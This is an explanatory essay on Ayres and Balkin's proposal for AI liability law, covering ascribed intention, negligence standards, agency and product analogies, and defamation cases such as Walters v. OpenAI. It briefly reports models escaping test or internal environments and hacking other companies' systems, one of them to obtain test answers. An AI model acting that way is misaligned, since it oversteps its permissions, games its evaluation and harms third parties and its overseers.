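# Ayres and Balkin on AI as "risky agents without intentions"

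## What do Ayres and Balkin propose, and why?

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address a gap that artificial intelligence may open in liability law. Many legal rules hold people liable for harm only if they had a certain state of mind when they caused it. Ayres and Balkin argue that AI programs, or at least today's, do not have intentions in the way humans do. If a salesman knowingly lies to a customer, the customer can sue for fraud, and the salesman's employer will usually have to pay. If a chatbot produces the same false sentence, people at the company may not have known about it, and the fraud claim may fail because nobody had the required state of mind. Ayres and Balkin want to close this gap by judging the people and companies behind a program against standards that do not depend on anyone's actual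 thoughts.

The essay is about eleven pages long and deals mostly with United States law. Ayres and Balkin dated their draft 1 June 2024. The online edition of the University of Chicago Law Review published the final version on 27 November 2024, with the argument unchanged.

### States of mind and standards of care

Lawyers call a required state of mind mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". Theft, for example, requires an intention to take someone else's property, so a traveller who takes a stranger's suitcase believing it is her own has not committed theft. Recklessness, a less culpable state of mind than purpose or knowledge, means consciously disregarding a substantial risk, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*.

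Negligence requires no such awareness. A driver who looks down at a phone and hits a cyclist has failed to take reasonable care, even if she noticed no danger. The standard is objective, meaning that a court compares what she did with what a reasonable person would have done. Under strict liability, a demolition firm whose explosives crack a neighbour's wall must pay even if it took every sensible precaution. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) lists such ultrahazardous activities among the American examples of strict liability, along with some forms of product liability. Fiduciaries, people whom others trust to look after their affairs, owe the highest standard of care. For example, an investment adviser may not quietly steer a client into a fund to earn a commission.

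The gap is widest in criminal law, where liability mostly depends on the defendant's state of mind, and in the parts of civil law where a culpable state of mind also matters. Ayres and Balkin name freedom of speech and copyright as two such parts. The gap is narrower in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, because it mostly uses objective standards.

### The people behind the program

Ayres and Balkin start from the premise that AI programs are never the responsible actors and that human beings are always the "real parties in interest". This term from procedural law refers to the people whose rights a lawsuit is really about, even if the suit names someone else. Some people deploy a technology and others feel its effects, and the law concerns the relation between the two groups. Ayres and Balkin therefore hold responsible those who design, deploy, host and use AI programs, whether as principals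 answering for an agent, as careless trainers and supervisors, or as hosts of something dangerous.

Balkin had been making this case for almost a decade. In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), he wrote that the main question was how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines cause benefits or injuries. He expected owners to be opportunistic, claiming credit for what their robots invented but pleading unpredictability when the robots defamed somebody or destroyed property. He also described a "substitution effect", in which people put robots and AI agents in the place of humans, but only for certain purposes and only as long as it suits them.

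Two more parts of the argument come from a lecture Balkin gave at Ohio State University in October 2016, which became a law review article the next year. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, Balkin (2016) called the belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside the program the "homunculus fallacy". His "three laws" were therefore laws for the humans and organisations that use robots. He also compared the harms of algorithms to pollution, since a business can use its computing power in ways that leave other people with the costs. In their 2024 essay, Ayres and Balkin restate this idea in tort terms, calling for rules that make AI companies bear the costs of the risks they create.

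In 2015, Balkin warned that robots and AI would strain the concept of foreseeability, because many people help build such systems and each contributor may be unable to foresee how or when an injury will happen. He thought liability without fault might stifle innovation and might not be appropriate in criminal law. Ayres and Balkin rely on foreseeability throughout their 2024 proposal but do not return to his earlier doubt about it.

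### Two strategies and one rule

Courts have long had to judge people whose minds they cannot read, and corporations, which have no single mind. Ayres and Balkin draw two techniques from that experience. One is ascribed intention, which means the law treats an actor as having intended something without proof that he did. Their example is tort law, which they say presumes that people who injure others intended the consequences of their actions.

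The other technique is to apply an objective standard of conduct, as negligence law does. Contract law likewise judges a party's intention by how a reasonable person would have understood their words and behaviour, so a woman who signs away her car as a private joke has still sold it if the buyer reasonably took her seriously. Agency law also uses the judgement of a reasonable person to decide whether one person is acting as another's agent. Ayres and Balkin call the two techniques "mirror images" of each other.

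Ayres and Balkin propose that courts, "where necessary", treat an AI program as having intended the reasonable and foreseeable results of its conduct. The people who design, maintain and implement the program would owe reasonable care in cases where a person would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness. If the human standard is already negligence, the highest care of a fiduciary, or strict liability, it would stay the same.

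The last part of that rule treats AI and human agents equally, but the part before it is stricter where AI is used. A broker who carelessly repeats a false rumour he believes has not committed fraud, whereas a firm whose AI program repeats the rumour would be liable if it had set the program up carelessly. Ayres and Balkin say that people should not get a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. That is a good principle, but it only supports equal treatment, so they have to rely on their argument about liberty to justify treating the firm more strictly than the broker.

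Ayres and Balkin cite a similar bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. It would remove the need to prove a culpable state of mind for violations of securities law and impose strict liability, except on a person who "took reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. That exception is wide enough to make the standard close to negligence.

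### How far ascribed intention reaches

The presumption about AI programs has weaker support than the rule for humans, because the authority behind it is more limited. Ayres and Balkin cite a comment in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, one of the American Law Institute's influential summaries of judge-made law. Under that comment, if an actor knows that consequences are certain, or substantially certain, to follow from his act and goes ahead anyway, the law treats him as if he had desired them.

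Ayres and Balkin quote only that sentence. The Ohio Supreme Court set out the rest in *Pariseau v. Wedge Products, Inc* (1988): once the probability drops below substantial certainty, the conduct "loses the character of intent" and becomes recklessness, and once it drops to a mere risk, the conduct is ordinary negligence. Many foreseeable consequences are less than substantially certain. For example, a man who speeds through a village can foresee that he might hit a child. Under the Restatement, he is negligent, perhaps reckless, but does not intend to hit anyone.

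The Restatement's test also isn't objective, because it depends on what the actor actually knew. Henderson and Twerski, who had drafted the Institute's restatement of product liability, treat intent as a subjective state of mind in *Intent and Recklessness in Torts* (2001). In their view, an actor intends a consequence only if the actor desires it or is aware that it is certain to follow. They reject as "far too broad" the idea that people intend everything their acts lead to, since a concept of intent that covers everything isn't useful. A court that applied the Restatement to an AI program would therefore have to work out what the program knew, which Ayres and Balkin set out to avoid. In a summary for the Oxford law faculty's blog, Ayres and Balkin word the presumption more cautiously, saying that actors intend foreseeable consequences "given the state of their knowledge". That qualification,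 which is not in the published essay, would again require a court to ask what the program knows.

European law has a similar difficulty. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) reads the European Union's AI Act as holding that a developer intends any foreseeable outcome, and calls this reasoning circular. The same objection applies here, because if "intended" just means "foreseeable", the word adds only the heavier consequences that the law attaches to deliberate wrongs.

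In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) criticise Ayres and Balkin's presumption for treating software as if it were a person, though they acknowledge that the essay ultimately places responsibility on humans. Balkin's earlier work offers a defence. In 2015 he suggested that the law might impute mens rea to a robot as a legal fiction, to make it easier to hold owners, operators and designers liable as employers or accomplices. A legal fiction doesn't require anyone to believe that the robot has intentions, but it does need limits, and Ayres and Balkin's only limit is "where necessary". Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more selective and propose a set of factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional under a particular legal doctrine.

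The choice between the two strategies matters because they don't always lead to the same result. Suppose a chain of used-car dealers has a chatbot that answers questions about the stock. The chain and the chatbot's developer tested it at length, connected it to the repair records, had staff check samples of its answers and warned customers to confirm anything important. No reasonable company would have done more. The chatbot still gives a false answer in about one conversation in 100,000, and one day it tells a buyer that a car has never been in an accident when it has. She overpays by $4,000 and sues for fraud.

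She loses under the objective standard because everyone took reasonable care, but she may well win under ascribed intention. Testing had measured the rate of false answers, so an occasional one was foreseeable, and the law therefore presumes that the chatbot intended to mislead her. If the chain must then answer for its chatbot as it would for a salesman, it pays for a deliberate fraud that no human committed and no reasonable precaution would have prevented, which amounts to strict liability. Henderson and Twerski point out that the same thing can happen to people. Someone who sets a stranger's broken arm without consent has on the face of it committed an intentional tort, however kind and sensible the act, although in that case a person did mean to touch the arm.

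Intent is harder to determine at scale. Over ten million conversations, the chain can be practically certain that about a hundred buyers will get a false answer, though it cannot know which ones. If certainty about the total is enough for intent, even a careful company will "intend" harm once it grows large enough. If the company must be certain about a particular buyer, the Restatement's test is not met and only the broader presumption covers the case.

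Ayres and Balkin do not say whether the presumption of intention or the objective standard prevails when the two conflict. In discussing defamation and copyright, however, they never base liability on an intention ascribed to the AI program. They ask instead whether the people involved acted reasonably. Their proposal therefore relies mainly on the objective standard and would lose little without the presumption.

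### The argument from liberty

Ayres and Balkin would hold those behind an AI program liable for carelessness even where a human would be liable only for something worse. They justify this difference by arguing that the best reason for subjective standards is to protect human liberty. If the law punished every careless error, people would hold back from saying and doing innocent and valuable things for fear of crossing the line, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

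Their main examples come from the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove actual malice, meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 over an advertisement with factual errors, and the Supreme Court answered that error is inevitable in free debate and that speech needs "breathing space" (Tone, 2026, *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*).

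The other example is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), on criminal prosecution for threats. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that speakers may censor themselves because they misjudge where the legal line falls, fear that a court will misjudge it, or fear the cost of litigation. Ayres and Balkin say the Court required that the defendant subjectively understood that he was putting others in fear. This slightly overstates the requirement, because the Court settled on recklessness, which requires only that the defendant consciously disregarded the risk.

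None of Kagan's reasons applies to computer programs. Ayres and Balkin write that today's programs exercise neither individual autonomy nor political liberty, and that the prospect of a lawsuit does not lead them to self-censor. There is therefore no interest in liberty to weigh against the harm.

Ayres and Balkin anticipate the objection that the First Amendment also protects listeners, who have a right to receive ideas and information whether or not the source has any rights. They answer that the level of protection is generally the same for speakers and listeners. If a speaker defames a public figure with actual malice, the law does not excuse him because an audience wanted to hear it. This is true, but it shows only that listeners' rights do not raise protection above the actual-malice rule. Ayres and Balkin also need to show that protection may fall below the rule when the speaker is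 a machine. If speakers and listeners have the same level of protection, one would expect the actual-malice rule to apply to what listeners hear from a machine too. Ayres and Balkin add that a subjective test makes little sense for a program with no subjective intentions, which is fair, but a court could apply the test to the developer.

American courts have not decided how far listeners' rights apply to AI output. According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, the trial judge in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights but declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling.

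A more serious objection is that companies and users pay the damages, not the programs, and fear of liability can chill their speech. Several free-speech scholars have made arguments that support this objection. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023) accept that AI programs have no constitutional rights, but would protect their output for the sake of the people who create the programs and, more importantly, the users, who have rights both to listen and to speak.

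In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, the First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh argued that companies that fear juries and legal bills will restrict what their programs produce, at least about named people, and that users will lose accurate information along with the false. A reporter can lower the risk of a negligence suit by checking a particular story, but an AI company may have no way to take that kind of care over each answer. A reporter also knows when the subject is a senator and can rely on the actual-malice rule. A program probably cannot reliably tell public figures from private ones, so precautions meant for private people would soften its answers about politicians too. Tone, who writes for the free-speech group FIRE, thinks the chilling effect is arguably stronger for AI developers than it was for the *New York Times*,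 because a developer, unlike a newspaper, cannot read every sentence before publishing it and might close off whole subjects.

This argument applies to Ayres and Balkin's essay, although none of these writers is replying to it. The two pieces by Volokh and his colleagues came out before the essay, and Tone's target is the wave of lawsuits against AI developers. Ayres and Balkin insist that humans are the real parties in interest, so they cannot base the case for a stricter standard on the program's lack of liberty. They need to show that a duty of reasonable care would not make developers and users too timid, but they say only that negligence is flexible enough not to chill useful innovation.

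It may well be flexible enough. Volokh considers the question difficult and acknowledges the opposing argument that makers of cars and other products face liability for negligent design, and that the threat of it pushes them to make safer products. Constitutional law already allows negligence claims in some defamation cases, so in those the proposal would not lower the required level of fault. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues that the output is not protected speech at all, though on its view the First Amendment still applies, less stringently, when government burdens human speech by regulating the tools people use for it.

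The objection is also limited to what an AI system says, which Tone separates from what it does. As an example of the latter, Tone cites an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into other companies' systems to find the answers to its test. Free speech has little to do with break-ins, and Tone would leave such cases to ordinary tort law. Ayres and Balkin's proposal looks much stronger in these cases.

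In criminal law, mens rea also keeps the state from branding people as wrongdoers when they chose no wrong. Convicting a program does it no injustice, a point that *Manipulation and the AI Act* attributes to the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch. But it would be unjust to convict a developer who chose no wrong. Under a literal reading of the essay's rule, a merely careless developer could be convicted of an offence that requires purpose from everybody else. Ayres and Balkin name criminal law in their opening paragraph as one of the fields with the problem, but they don't work through a criminal case.

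## Do the comparisons with agents, employees and products hold?

A court applying an objective standard must still decide whose conduct to judge. For that, Ayres and Balkin borrow from the law on people who act through others. They compare the user of an AI program to a principal, who is responsible for what an agent does on the principal's behalf. They compare those who train, supervise or design a program to an employer who supervises staff badly and to a manufacturer whose product has a design defect. They would also require anyone who hosts a program for others to guard against the harm it might foreseeably cause.

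The choice of comparison affects who pays and what the victim must prove. A principal can owe damages without having done anything wrong, whereas a supervisor, designer or host owes them only if they were careless.

### Contracts made by software

The comparison with agents works best for contracts. If a hotel's purchasing manager orders 500 chairs, the hotel has to pay for them even if nobody else there knew about the order. Ayres and Balkin want the same result when software places the order. They cite a Connecticut statute under which two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract that no individual has reviewed. The chair-maker would have to prove only that the software was acting for the hotel, not that anyone there was careless.

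Taken literally, agency law does not cover software. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires an agent to be a "person", meaning a human being, an organisation, a government or another entity that can hold rights and duties. Agency also requires both sides to consent, which Desai and Riedl argue software cannot do. The threat of lawsuits and lost pay restrains human agents but not software.

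But Ayres and Balkin write only that AI programs are "like agents", and an important reason for binding principals to their agents' bargains applies to software too. As Desai and Riedl explain, if principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones, nobody could rely on an agent. The chair-maker needs that protection whether or not the hotel's buyer consented to anything.

The comparison with human agents is harder to apply to mistakes, because a human agent's authority extends to what she reasonably believes her principal wants. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose boss tells her to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. She picks a $150 courier over rivals that charge $100 and $75, and she probably stays within her authority because the boss left the choice to her. Kolt points out that it is difficult and controversial to say what an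 AI agent "believes". A court could instead ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions.

Under that test, the hotel may not be bound by the order if its software orders 50,000 chairs. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan doubts that contract or agency law makes a business liable when its customer-service model malfunctions and makes a mistaken offer. Ramakrishnan suggests that the customer might sue the model's developer instead. Ayres and Balkin are right that a principal should not be able to plead ignorance of what its software did, but that doesn't settle which of the software's mistakes bind the principal.

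Desai and Riedl reject the direct use of agency law, and they name Ayres and Balkin among those who make this mistake. Their description of the essay is only partly accurate. They say Ayres and Balkin would treat AI agents as "unmanaged, risky agents", but "unmanaged" is Desai and Riedl's word, and it nearly reverses the proposal, which requires companies to train, regulate and maintain their programs. They also object that Ayres and Balkin ask software to avoid negligence and to exercise fiduciary care. Some of the essay's wording can be read that way, but its rule places both duties on the people and companies behind the program. Desai and Riedl add that Ayres and Balkin "end up admitting" that software lacks intentions, but the essay starts from that premise in its first paragraph.

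### No discount for using a machine

Ayres and Balkin's rule against a reduced duty of care would stop a firm from avoiding legal duties by using software instead of staff. A wealth manager who replaces a human adviser with a program would still owe clients a fiduciary's care.

Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its chatbot's mistake. In 2022 the chatbot wrongly told a customer that a lower price was available, and the airline refused to honour it. The customer went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where, according to Desai and Riedl, the airline suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It also denied that it could be liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", an argument that would have excused a human clerk's mistake too. The tribunal rejected the defence in *Moffatt v. Air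 Canada* (2024), so using a chatbot did not reduce the airline's liability.

California has since passed a statute, AB 316 (2025), which Ramakrishnan describes as prohibiting defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability. This is similar to Ayres and Balkin's rule but narrower, because it helps only claimants who already have a claim and does not set a standard of care. A customer suing for fraud over a chatbot's lie would still have to prove somebody's state of mind.

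Ayres and Balkin's rule has a gap of its own. It concerns the duty of care, but employers often have to pay for an employee's mistake even when they took care themselves. Suppose a pharmacy clerk answering a question about doses reads the wrong line of a chart, and a customer ends up in hospital. Under respondeat superior the pharmacy must pay, however well it chose, trained and supervised the clerk, because the clerk was careless in the course of her work. If a program gives the same wrong answer, and the pharmacy is liable only for failing to take reasonable care over the program, a careful pharmacy pays nothing. The pharmacy's own duty of care hasn't changed, but the customer has lost a claim she would have had against it if a human had given the answer.

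Ayres and Balkin probably want the pharmacy to pay. They describe respondeat superior as a special case of the principal's liability and say strict liability should apply to AI wherever it applies to humans. But the pharmacy was liable only for the clerk's wrongs, not for all her errors. To treat the program the same way, a court has to decide whether the program was careless.

### When is a machine careless?

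One answer is to compare the program with a human who does the same job. If a competent clerk would not have given that dose, the program was negligent. This works fairly well for the pharmacy, but Ramakrishnan gives several reasons to think it won't work in general.

Comparing an AI system with human professionals can be circular. If nearly all doctors come to rely on one diagnostic model, its error rate will match the profession's, so it can never fall below the professional standard. In other cases there is no human to compare the system with, as when an AI assistant that runs a whole house malfunctions and burns it down. Other AI systems aren't an obvious standard either, because a court would have to decide whether to compare systems with the same architecture, the same computing power or the same task.

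Asking whether an AI system was negligent can also distract from what its developer did. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the chatbot made the answer up, a court might call it negligent, as it would a professional who invented facts for a client. But if the chatbot took the answer from a faulty database that its developer supplied, the court would have to ask whether the chatbot should have distrusted the developer. It would make more sense to ask whether the developer was careless about the database.

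Ramakrishnan also worries that holding a developer liable for its model's negligence could distort its choice of safeguards. The developer could train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it could check users' identities before giving them access to a dangerous capability. Only the refusals make the model itself look careful, so the developer has some reason to prefer them even if identity checks would prevent more harm.

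Respondeat superior makes employers liable only for what employees do within their work. If someone sends an AI agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange, the doctrine would probably not cover the fraud. It also does not fit a developer that gives its model away, because a model on someone else's computer no longer acts on the developer's behalf.

Most of these examples are about developers of general-purpose models, and they are persuasive in that setting. They are a weaker objection to comparing a pharmacy's program with its clerk, because a business that gives software a job people used to do can be held to the standard for people in that job, at least until people stop doing it.

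### Training and supervision

If the claim is about careless training or supervision, the court can examine people instead of the program. A business may be liable for using a badly trained program, and a developer for designing or training it badly. The victim must prove both the carelessness and that it caused the harm. Ramakrishnan discusses an argument by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil that victims will often be unable to prove causation. Someone who followed dangerous advice from a model would have to show that more testing would have prevented the advice, which is difficult when nobody can trace how the model produced it.

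Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the carelessness is clear, or when the usual rules would exclude a whole class of deserving claimants. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, makes a similar point using the example of medical malpractice, where it can be uncertain how a treatment affected the patient's recovery. Herbosch concludes that tort law needs targeted refinements for AI rather than a new regime.

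Kolt, who lists the essay among earlier work on artificial agents, gives reasons to doubt that supervision will work. An employer can usually count on an employee's wish to earn money and keep her job. AI agents do not necessarily care about either, and a developer that made them care about their own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. AI agents also often fail because they are incompetent, not because they are disloyal, and a bonus would not make them more competent. They may also work too fast and on too large a scale for people to monitor. Companies could use other AI agents as monitors, but those might fail in the same ways.

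Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. They use agency law to identify harms to avoid and look to software engineering for ways to avoid them. Much online business runs through application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program requests data or services from another. An AI agent can buy blueberries from a shop only if the shop's system accepts the order, so the shop has a chance to set limits. They also want developers to train AI agents to respect a fiduciary's duty of loyalty, and to make the agents' actions easier to explain so that users can prevent or correct mistakes.

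These controls are better suited to shopping than to hacking. Ramakrishnan cites an advanced model that escaped while its developer was using it internally and hacked another company, which had not agreed to cooperate. Controls also don't determine who pays when they fail, but they can help a court judge whether a company was careful. A company that ignored an available spending limit would struggle to show it had been.

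Even if Kolt is right that some AI agents cannot be supervised adequately, their users and developers could still be liable. Ayres and Balkin include the decision to use AI at all among the choices the law should regulate. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer would invite punitive damages if it released a dangerous model and then pleaded that it could not reduce the danger.

### Defective products

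Ayres and Balkin call liability for defective design "the best analogy" for careless design and training. They have in mind the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The test resembles negligence but can require the claimant to prove less. Under the California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, the claimant has to prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, taking account of whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant has to prove the carelessness. Ayres and Balkin do not say whether they want to shift the burden of proof to the defendant.

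At least one court has treated chatbots as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the suit against Character.AI that also raised the question of listeners' rights, a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. According to Ramakrishnan, it held that the company's chatbots were products for product liability purposes. The ruling only allowed the suit to continue, and the parties later settled without resolving whether the chatbot was defective.

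The law on other software is unsettled too. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In 2023 a California trial court held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them go ahead. Ayres and Balkin's standard could apply either way, because a duty of reasonable care does not depend on whether software counts as a product.

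Ramakrishnan is open to product liability for AI but thinks the case for it is weaker than many scholars suppose. Jurors looking for a design flaw may overlook a developer's failure to test the model or to have staff watch for misuse. Product liability also covers only products that are sold or distributed, so it would not help people harmed by a model stolen from a careless developer or by one the developer used only internally.

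Product law also tends to focus on the customer. Ramakrishnan cites a case in which a third party turned a company's fertiliser into a weapon. The court dismissed the injured person's claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A similar test would do little to help the victim of a cyberattack if the attacker's AI model had worked as its users expected.

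Ayres and Balkin can accept most of this, since they use product law as an analogy and separately cover people who carelessly deploy a program. Herbosch takes the comparison further and argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. That would be stricter than Ayres and Balkin's approach, because a claimant can usually win a manufacturing defect case without proving that anyone was careless.

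### Hosts

Ayres and Balkin say least about hosting, and they do not name an established body of law as a model for it. If a reasonable person would know that a program may cause harm, its host must make it "reasonably safe to use in ordinary circumstances". The victim would have to prove that the danger was foreseeable and that the host failed to take reasonable precautions.

But very different people can be hosts. Ramakrishnan imagines a hobbyist who downloads a free model and builds it into a public app, where it tells suicidal users where to find tall buildings nearby. Product liability can reach everyone in the chain of distribution, which seems harsh on the hobbyist. A reasonableness test handles the case better because a court can expect less of a hobbyist than of the company that trained the model. Ramakrishnan suggests that liability for many businesses further along the supply chain,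 such as data suppliers and cloud providers, might require gross negligence or recklessness.

### Wrongs that negligence law does not cover

Ramakrishnan cites Ayres and Balkin as allies in defending negligence, though he disagrees with them about whether AI can have intentions. He also raises a problem they do not discuss, that the duty of care does not protect people against every kind of harm. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender who had no special relationship with them relied on it and lost money. New York's highest court denied the lender recovery.

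Ramakrishnan compares an AI developer to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts talking about the markets. Anyone who buys shares on the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader, even if he was careless with the cage. Under current doctrine, someone cheated out of her savings by a carelessly tested chatbot is in much the same position. Negligence law also does little for a shopper wrongly detained by a store's security robots, or for a child severely distressed by a chatbot's sexual messages.

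Ayres and Balkin want reasonable care to replace the states of mind that wrongs such as fraud require. If they mean that the victim should bring an ordinary negligence claim, she may get nothing even from a careless company. They would do better to keep the fraud claim and change only the state of mind it requires, and their rule can be read that way.

Ramakrishnan would instead give developers a new duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a human did them. Courts would consider each kind of wrong separately, because a general duty to avoid causing distress, for example, might make a developer liable to users who grieve when it retires a model.

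Ramakrishnan finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee responsible. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that there was a special risk of fraud. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer is even closer to the wrong, because it made the agent rather than merely hiring it. This duty would bring the law close to what Ayres and Balkin want, with a fuller legal basis than they provide.

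Ramakrishnan's other proposal would let a victim go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. A stronger version would require the company to prove that it had been careful. Many states already have a similar rule for products.

Such a rule would help the pharmacy's customer, who doesn't know how the program was tested. But the pharmacy could still win by showing that it took every reasonable precaution, a defence that would not have helped it if the clerk had misread the chart.

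## What would the approach change in defamation and copyright, and what have courts done?

Ayres and Balkin apply their rule to defamation and copyright, with opposite effects for AI companies. In defamation, it would make the companies easier to sue, at least when the plaintiff is a public figure. Copyright law already makes people liable for copying regardless of intent, so there the rule would mostly give AI companies a defence.

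### A model that invents crimes

Ayres and Balkin imagine someone asking a language model to list a named person's crimes. The model produces offences that never happened, with dates. Suppose a landlord asks about Ms Brown, who has applied to rent a flat from him. He reads about a 2014 burglary conviction that does not exist and turns her down.

Ayres and Balkin think a language model is better compared to a defectively designed product than to a newspaper reporter. If a newspaper had printed the accusation, Brown could argue that the reporter should have checked the court records, but a language model predicts text in response to a prompt without first researching the subject. Under their approach, a court would ask what the designers could reasonably have done about invented accusations in general, rather than what anybody should have known about Brown. For example, they might have blocked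 claims about a named person's crimes unless the system had found a source for them.

Designers would have to choose training material carefully, build filters to catch harmful output, test the system thoroughly and keep updating it as new problems appear. They would also have to warn users when a model is especially likely to be wrong or when its errors are especially likely to do damage, but a warning would not excuse a careless design. They could not use a user's misuse of the model as a defense if the misuse was foreseeable.

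Several firms may share this work. One pretrains a model, another trains it further for a particular purpose, and a third offers it to the public. Ayres and Balkin say each firm's duty depends on its role, but they don't assign particular duties. Presumably Brown would blame the first firm for bad training data and the third for a missing filter.

Brown is a private person and can already sue for negligence in most states, so for her the proposal would change only what counts as negligence. If she were a senator, she would have to prove actual malice under current law, but the proposal would let her sue for negligence. A state court could not make that change on its own, because the actual-malice rule comes from the First Amendment.

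Ayres and Balkin do not discuss another possible obstacle, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which gives internet companies broad immunity for what other people post. Eugene Volokh rejects this defence for AI output in his article *Large Libel Models?*, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship.

If the landlord posted the list on a neighbourhood forum, he would become a publisher. Because he has intentions, Ayres and Balkin would apply ordinary defamation law to him, with two qualifications. First, anyone who designs a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, would be acting with actual malice. Second, users would have to take reasonable steps to verify what a model produces and not spread anything they know, or reasonably should know, is false and defamatory.

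The second qualification is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. "Reasonably should know" is a negligence standard, but Ayres and Balkin justify a more lenient standard by pointing to a liberty that a human critic of a senator has. They may mean that people now know that models invent things, so anyone who repeats a model's accusation without checking it is reckless. A 2025 commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, makes that argument about journalists who rely on generated information. But recklessness depends on what the particular person knew, and not every user knows how these models fail.

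### Walters v. OpenAI

The suit that Ayres and Balkin cite for their example ended in May 2025, six months after they published. Journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary included a false accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled from the foundation. Riehl confirmed within 90 minutes that this was untrue, but Walters sued. Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI without a trial on three separate grounds: no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no recoverable damages.

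Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes produce falsehoods. Law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes Cason's answer that this rule would be "a standard of strict liability, not negligence", because no amount of care would protect the developer. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to avoid errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut him.

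Cason compared OpenAI with other publishers, which is close to the comparison Ayres and Balkin reject. But the evidence that decided the point was about design. Ayres and Balkin's rule would have required Walters to produce the same kind of evidence, so he would have lost under it too.

Under Ayres and Balkin's rule, Walters would not have had to prove actual malice. Cason held that he needed evidence that somebody at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false. The gap that worries Ayres and Balkin is real here, because nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does, so a public figure can hardly ever prove this about a falsehood that appears for the first time.

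Goldman, who thought the suit was terrible, also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice. A company that size largely sets the industry standard, so it will nearly always meet that standard, while smaller firms may not. The product comparison helps because it lets a claimant argue that a safer design was feasible even if no competitor had adopted it.

Cason gave warnings more weight than Ayres and Balkin would. She counted OpenAI's disclaimers among its precautions and also relied on them in finding that the output did not state "actual facts". But Riehl was unusually well informed. He knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction, and the version he used had a training cut-off before the lawsuit began. The landlord in the earlier example may know none of this. Tedone (2026) argues in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that disclaimers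 may matter less as people come to trust AI at work and stop verifying its answers. If a disclaimer were always enough to avoid liability, companies would have little reason to fear defamation suits, however badly they designed their models.

### Suits since Walters

A company's state of mind is easier to prove once somebody has complained. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI products generated false statements that he had committed crimes, including sexual assault and stalking. He complained publicly in December 2023 and wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in his suit date from after those letters. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. She accepted that the right people at Google might have learned of the falsehoods from the letters and done nothing.

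Starbuck will still have to prove actual malice in the individuals responsible for the output, not in Google as a whole. Adams noted that little case law addresses who those individuals are when an AI system produces the words. In Delaware, a claim survives this stage if it could possibly succeed, so her ruling is weak evidence that Starbuck will win. She distinguished *Walters* because Cason had a full record of evidence, and she left the effect of Google's disclaimers to be decided later.

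Starbuck bases some of his allegations on output he says the chatbot produced, which stated that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck calls the chatbot unreliable but relies on its output. Adams let the allegations stand until the parties had gathered evidence because she could not rule out that the chatbot could report accurately on its own design. Even if the bias was deliberately engineered, the malice would be that of people at Google.

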